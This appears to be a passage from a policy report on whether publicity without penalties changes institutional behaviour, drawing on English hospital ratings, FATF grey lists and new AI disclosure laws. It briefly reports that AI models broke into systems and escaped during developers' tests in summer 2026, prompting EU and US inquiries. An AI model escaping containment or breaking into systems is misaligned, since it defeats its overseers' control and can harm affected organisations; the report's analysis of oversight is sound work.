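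Each hospital trust in England runs one or more public hospitals. From 2001 to 2005 the government gave every trust a yearly rating of zero to three stars. The ratings depended most on nine key targets, six of which concerned waiting times. In the first year the health secretary called the 12 trusts with no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

Wales makes a good comparison because its hospitals had worked under the same system until shortly before, and their funding grew at a similar pace. The Welsh government also set waiting-time targets, but it did not rank hospitals, and many managers believed that missing a target would bring extra money.

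*Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) uses quarterly counts of the patients on each trust's waiting list from June 1999 to March 2006. It estimates that the English targets eliminated waits of more than a year at a typical hospital and cut the number of patients waiting between 9 and 12 months by 67%. By the end of 2005, English targets allowed nine months from a family doctor's referral to admission, while Welsh targets allowed three years. In 2005, more than 7,000 Welsh patients had been waiting over 18 months, according to *Reputations count* (Bevan, Evans and Nuti, 2018).

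Hospitals achieved some of this by changing the order in which they treated patients. They admitted the patients closest to the limit and made others wait longer than before, until they were close to it too. The University of Bristol's *The success of ‘naming and shaming’* calls this "tail gunning". Besley and colleagues calculate that average waits in the first two years would have been up to a month shorter without it, but the effect had disappeared by the fourth year. They found little sign that other kinds of care suffered.

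This change was expensive, and publicity seldom brings about expensive changes at AI companies. Higher government funding covered much of the cost, but Wales had similar funding and did not improve in the same way.

It is less clear whether managers feared shame or dismissal, and Bevan and Hamblin (2009) leave the question open in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*. Shame did hurt staff and trusts. At one hospital with no stars, nurses asked for changing rooms because strangers accosted them in the street when they wore their uniforms. Low-rated trusts also found it harder to recruit. Bevan and Fasolo (2013), in *Models of governance of public services*, add that ministers seem to have relied less on sackings once managers understood the system, and waiting times kept falling. But the fear of dismissal could have persisted without new sackings every year,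 because managers had already seen six colleagues lose their jobs.

Ambulance services responded to the ratings similarly. England expected each service to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Only 3 of 32 services met this target in 2000–01, before the ratings covered them, but 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05. The ratings had no eight-minute target for less urgent calls, and in each of those years only one service reached 75% of them that quickly. Wales missed its target for life-threatening calls, and its government lowered the target to 65% and then to 60%. The English services clearly worked on what counted towards their stars, although Bevan and Hamblin also discuss evidence that some of them gamed the figures. A bad rating threatened a chief executive's job as well as their reputation, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of publicity from the effect of a penalty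 either.

Schools provide a better test, because ministers cannot sack the head of a failing school. Even so, Welsh exam results fell behind English ones after Wales dropped its league tables. School governors could dismiss a head in both countries, but the tables may have made English governors more willing to do so, in which case the tables worked by raising *q*.

New York's figures on heart surgery support the same conclusion. Since 1989 the state has published death rates after bypass operations for each hospital and surgeon. Patients kept going to the hospitals with high death rates, and insurers did not reward the better ones. Even so, the hospitals that the state named as unusually bad improved, while most of the others made little use of the data. By 1992 New York had the lowest death rate of any state, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. However, the health department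 that published the figures also licensed the hospitals, and some surgeons may have lowered their death rates by turning away the sickest patients.

Italy's Lombardy region first paid hospitals for better performance and later published their results. Surgeons should repair a broken hip within two days, and in 2011 Lombardy's hospitals did so for 39% of patients. The payments began in 2012, with results kept private, and the figure reached 47% in 2014. The region then published the results, and by 2015 the figure was 57%. Publicity seems to have added to the effect of the payments, though this is one indicator over a single year.

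Nuti, Vola and colleagues (2015), in *Making governance work in the health care sector*, compared 14 indicators across all the Italian regions. They concluded that public comparison worked only where regional governments built it into how they ran their services, for instance by linking it to chief executives' pay. Their laboratory designed the comparison system that the most successful regions used, so they have an interest in the result. Yet although they favour publicity, their conclusion is close to the sceptics' view.

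### The Financial Action Task Force and the banks

Sometimes the readers of a published list impose the penalty. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and periodically reviews how countries apply them, as Lawfare explains. It cannot fine a government, but it keeps a "blacklist" of the worst offenders and can ask its members to take measures against them. Its "grey list" names countries with serious weaknesses that have promised to fix them. The FATF monitors these countries more closely but imposes no direct penalty, so the grey list is a good test of whether publicity works without one.

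In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) argues that banks and investors provide the missing penalty. When a country is on the list, a bank treats its customers there as riskier. It takes longer to check their payments and charges them more, or moves its business elsewhere. Companies in the listed country then have a reason to want a better law. In a talk at UCLA, Morse said that the list "doesn't look particularly coercive" but ends up very expensive for the countries on it.

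Estimates of that cost vary widely. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) found that money flowing into grey-listed countries fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP, according to White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*. *Do Warnings Change Behavior* estimates a fall of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. It compared flows just before and just after FATF announced its decisions, so a country's existing troubles are less likely to explain the drop.

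A country that loses money after a listing may still reform for some other reason. The working paper *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) reports results that cast doubt on the idea that market losses drive reform. If those results are right, governments may respond mainly to embarrassment in front of other finance ministries, which would count against sceptics of publicity without penalties, or to fear of the blacklist, which would support them.

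Even if Morse is right, the case only partly supports the objection. FATF obtains reforms without punishing grey-listed countries itself, because banks use its findings in decisions they have to make anyway. But the banks' own regulators can fine them for handling criminal money, and European law makes them carry out extra checks on countries on the EU's high-risk list, which largely follows FATF's.

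Insurers and large business customers could take the banks' role for AI. If an insurer charged more to cover companies that use models from a developer with a failing safety grade, the grade would reduce the developer's sales, even though the grader had gained no new power. This would work only if the grade predicted losses well enough for an insurer to risk money on it, and nobody has shown that any current index does.

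### What the new disclosure laws enforce

A developer's safety framework began as a voluntary statement. Consumer law already prohibited deceptive claims, but no law specifically required a developer to publish a framework or follow it. California, New York and the European Union have changed this:

| Law | What the largest developers must disclose | Who enforces it | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
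| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework; a report with each new frontier model, covering its risks and any outside testing; serious incidents, reported to the state within 15 days | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, taking effect in January 2027 | Similar documents; serious incidents, reported to the state within 72 hours | The state attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
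| The EU's AI Act, whose fines for these models became available in August 2026 | A public summary of training data; risk assessments and serious incidents, mainly reported to the regulator | The European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and publish summaries where these would help reduce serious risks. A company that refuses to sign must show that it meets the same legal duties in some other way.

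Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside experts will test each model for biological risks before release, and the developer skips the test. Before SB 53, the developer mainly risked a bad grade or an awkward news story. Now it must follow its published framework and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. An employee can report the missing test with legal protection against retaliation, and the attorney general can sue. A watchdog can compare the published documents with what the company did and report any contradiction to someone who can act on it.

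In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said the company had left out safeguards that its own framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. SB 53 means that a court might have to decide what the framework's wording meant, whereas before the law the two sides could only have argued about it.

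SB 53 lets each developer word its own framework and sets no minimum standard, so a developer can comply by promising little and keeping its word. It can also weaken an existing promise if it publishes a justification, and Zhu's study of silent revisions suggests that many developers would do so. Developers have more reason to keep their promises vague when a precise one can lead to a lawsuit.

The American fines are also small. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $180 million a day, or $1 million every eight minutes. At that rate, three per cent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion, although the EU calculates its fines from the previous financial year, when Anthropic's revenue was much lower. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, which could cost more than any fine.

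The Toxics Release Inventory, an American pollution law, makes factories report how much of each listed chemical they release but does not limit the amount. Besley and colleagues cite research by Archon Fung and Dara O'Rourke, who found that releases fell by 45% in the first eight years and credited public pressure on the worst polluters. The factories reported their own figures, and other pollution rules changed in the same years, so publicity probably doesn't account for all of the 45%. Ray Pawson reviewed the inventory and five other schemes for naming poor performers, and judged that only one of the six had worked, a British index of the most frequently stolen cars.

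### The Commerce Department's order

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the arrangement that emerged that summer as licensing in practice.

No monitor that can only publish appears to have made a frontier developer withdraw its leading product, even after years of criticism. To do that, a monitor would have to threaten a larger loss than the withdrawal itself would cause. Mowshowitz's revenue figures for the third quarter imply that Anthropic earned about $127 million a day in the second quarter. As a rough estimate, if only a tenth of that depended on the two models, 19 days without them would have cost about $240 million. The department did not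 have to threaten a loss of that size because it could prohibit the sales.

The threat of an order can be enough to change what a developer does. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A nonprofit making the same request in public would almost certainly have failed.

The order is strong evidence that sanctions can bring about changes that publicity has not, but much weaker evidence that sanctions make AI safer, because an official can act just as quickly on a mistaken or political judgement. Earlier that year the US government had punished Anthropic for keeping safety limits on the use of its models. When a monitor publishes its evidence, outsiders can at least check whether a demand makes sense, and they would need the same evidence to judge a government order.

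### Europe considers formal investigations

The European Commission has moved more slowly. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that European officials were looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over their models' break-ins that summer. The Commission asked both companies to describe the breaches and say whether any organisations in the EU had been affected.

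People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It had not accused OpenAI or Anthropic of breaking the law.

If the Commission brings a case, the companies have a serious legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research and the models escaped during tests. Officials could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act requires such assessments (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A defeat for the Commission would leave a gap in oversight of what developers do with models before release, which is already what outside monitors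 see least.

The inquiry also shows how disclosure can lead to a penalty without any finding by a monitor. Both companies published accounts of the incidents, which gave regulators something to investigate. If silence is safer, a developer that expects to be punished for admitting a breach may describe the next one vaguely or not at all. Punishing concealment more heavily than the breach would reduce this problem, provided that someone can discover the concealment.

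### OpenAI appoints a critic

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Paul Christiano was joining the board of its foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Christiano, a prominent researcher on keeping AI under human control, had once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that there was a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term", and that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk enough.

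The appointment looks like a victory for OpenAI's critics, but OpenAI also had a legal reason to make it. The Hugging Face incident had been in the news since July, and Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) described renewed scrutiny of the company's safety procedures. The legal reason came from an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general that let OpenAI restructure its business. One condition gave the foundation a year to add a director who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board.

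*OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page by critics of the company, says the appointment came about six weeks before the deadline. Counting from the date on the agreement, 27 October 2025, the gap was closer to seven weeks. The critics call the appointment both the minimum the agreement required and a public relations move.

It helps to separate three decisions: whether to appoint a director of this kind, when to do it and whom to choose.

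- **Whether:** The agreement almost completely explains this. OpenAI had to find somebody by late October even if nobody was criticising it.
- **When:** The deadline explains an appointment in the autumn well enough. Criticism may have brought it forward by a few weeks. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic came only the day before the announcement, so it can hardly have caused the appointment.
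- **Whom:** The condition did not require an expert on AI safety, let alone one who thought the industry was on a dangerous course. The two directors OpenAI had added in July were executives from banking and finance, and both joined the for-profit board as well. Public concern about safety is a plausible reason for choosing Christiano, but the foundation's safety committee also needed expertise after the summer's incidents, and OpenAI already knew his work.

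Publicity therefore explains little about why the new seat was created, though it may partly explain why Christiano was chosen for it. Minutes or emails showing when OpenAI first approached him, and whom else it considered, could settle much of this. If the company approached him before July, the reaction to the Hugging Face incident could not explain the choice.

OpenAI had planned to end its nonprofit's control of the company, and former employees, academics and campaigners objected publicly. In May 2025 it dropped that part of the plan, saying it had listened to civic leaders and talked to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general had legal powers over charities that the campaigners lacked. This is one of the better AI examples of critics and enforcers working on the same problem, because nonprofit control was important to the company's future and OpenAI named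 both groups when it explained its decision.

A new director also does not prove that the company's conduct has changed. Two of the foundation's 11 directors now sit only on its board, and the other nine also sit on the for-profit company's board. Christiano wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". A monitor could apply that test by checking whether the safety committee delays a release or publishes a disagreement with management.

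### How publicity can create a penalty

Defenders of publicity reply that penalties themselves depend on public opinion, because legislators create them, often after somebody has exposed a problem. A monitor whose findings carry no penalty this year may have a law behind it in two years. Britain's Bribery Act followed years of published criticism, and Congress acted on the accident investigators' advice about duck boats, but both also took a scandal or a disaster.

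SB 53 is the best-documented example in AI. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter safety bill and asked three academics to lead a report on how California should govern the technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and recommended more disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. Newsom signed SB 53 about three months after the final report came out, and his office said the law built on the report.

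Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's two lead writers, had led the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who belonged to the writing group, had repeated the audit of face-analysis software. So researchers who could only publish scores helped shape a law that an attorney general can enforce.

The scores probably influenced what the law contained more than whether California passed one. The legislature had already passed the stricter bill, so some kind of safety law was likely. The researchers' work gave the governor a milder alternative that he was willing to sign. He had vetoed the stricter bill before he commissioned the report, so the argument that the emphasis on transparency helped replace a tough law with a weak one is unconvincing.

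Publicity also created this penalty slowly. SB 53 took effect more than two years after the first transparency index, in October 2023, and its fine was one that a large developer could easily afford. Investigators moved much faster after the Hugging Face incident. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, California's attorney general had announced an investigation by early September 2026, and in October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI itself wrote to Newsom after the incident to ask for stronger rules under SB 53, including independent audits and controls for shutting models down. It made some changes without waiting for a law, but the critics point out that those remain voluntary.

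The companies can also use publicity and lobbying to block or weaken penalties, and state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. If a court struck down SB 53, a watchdog could still compare a developer's framework with its conduct, but the attorney general could no longer sue under that law if they differed.
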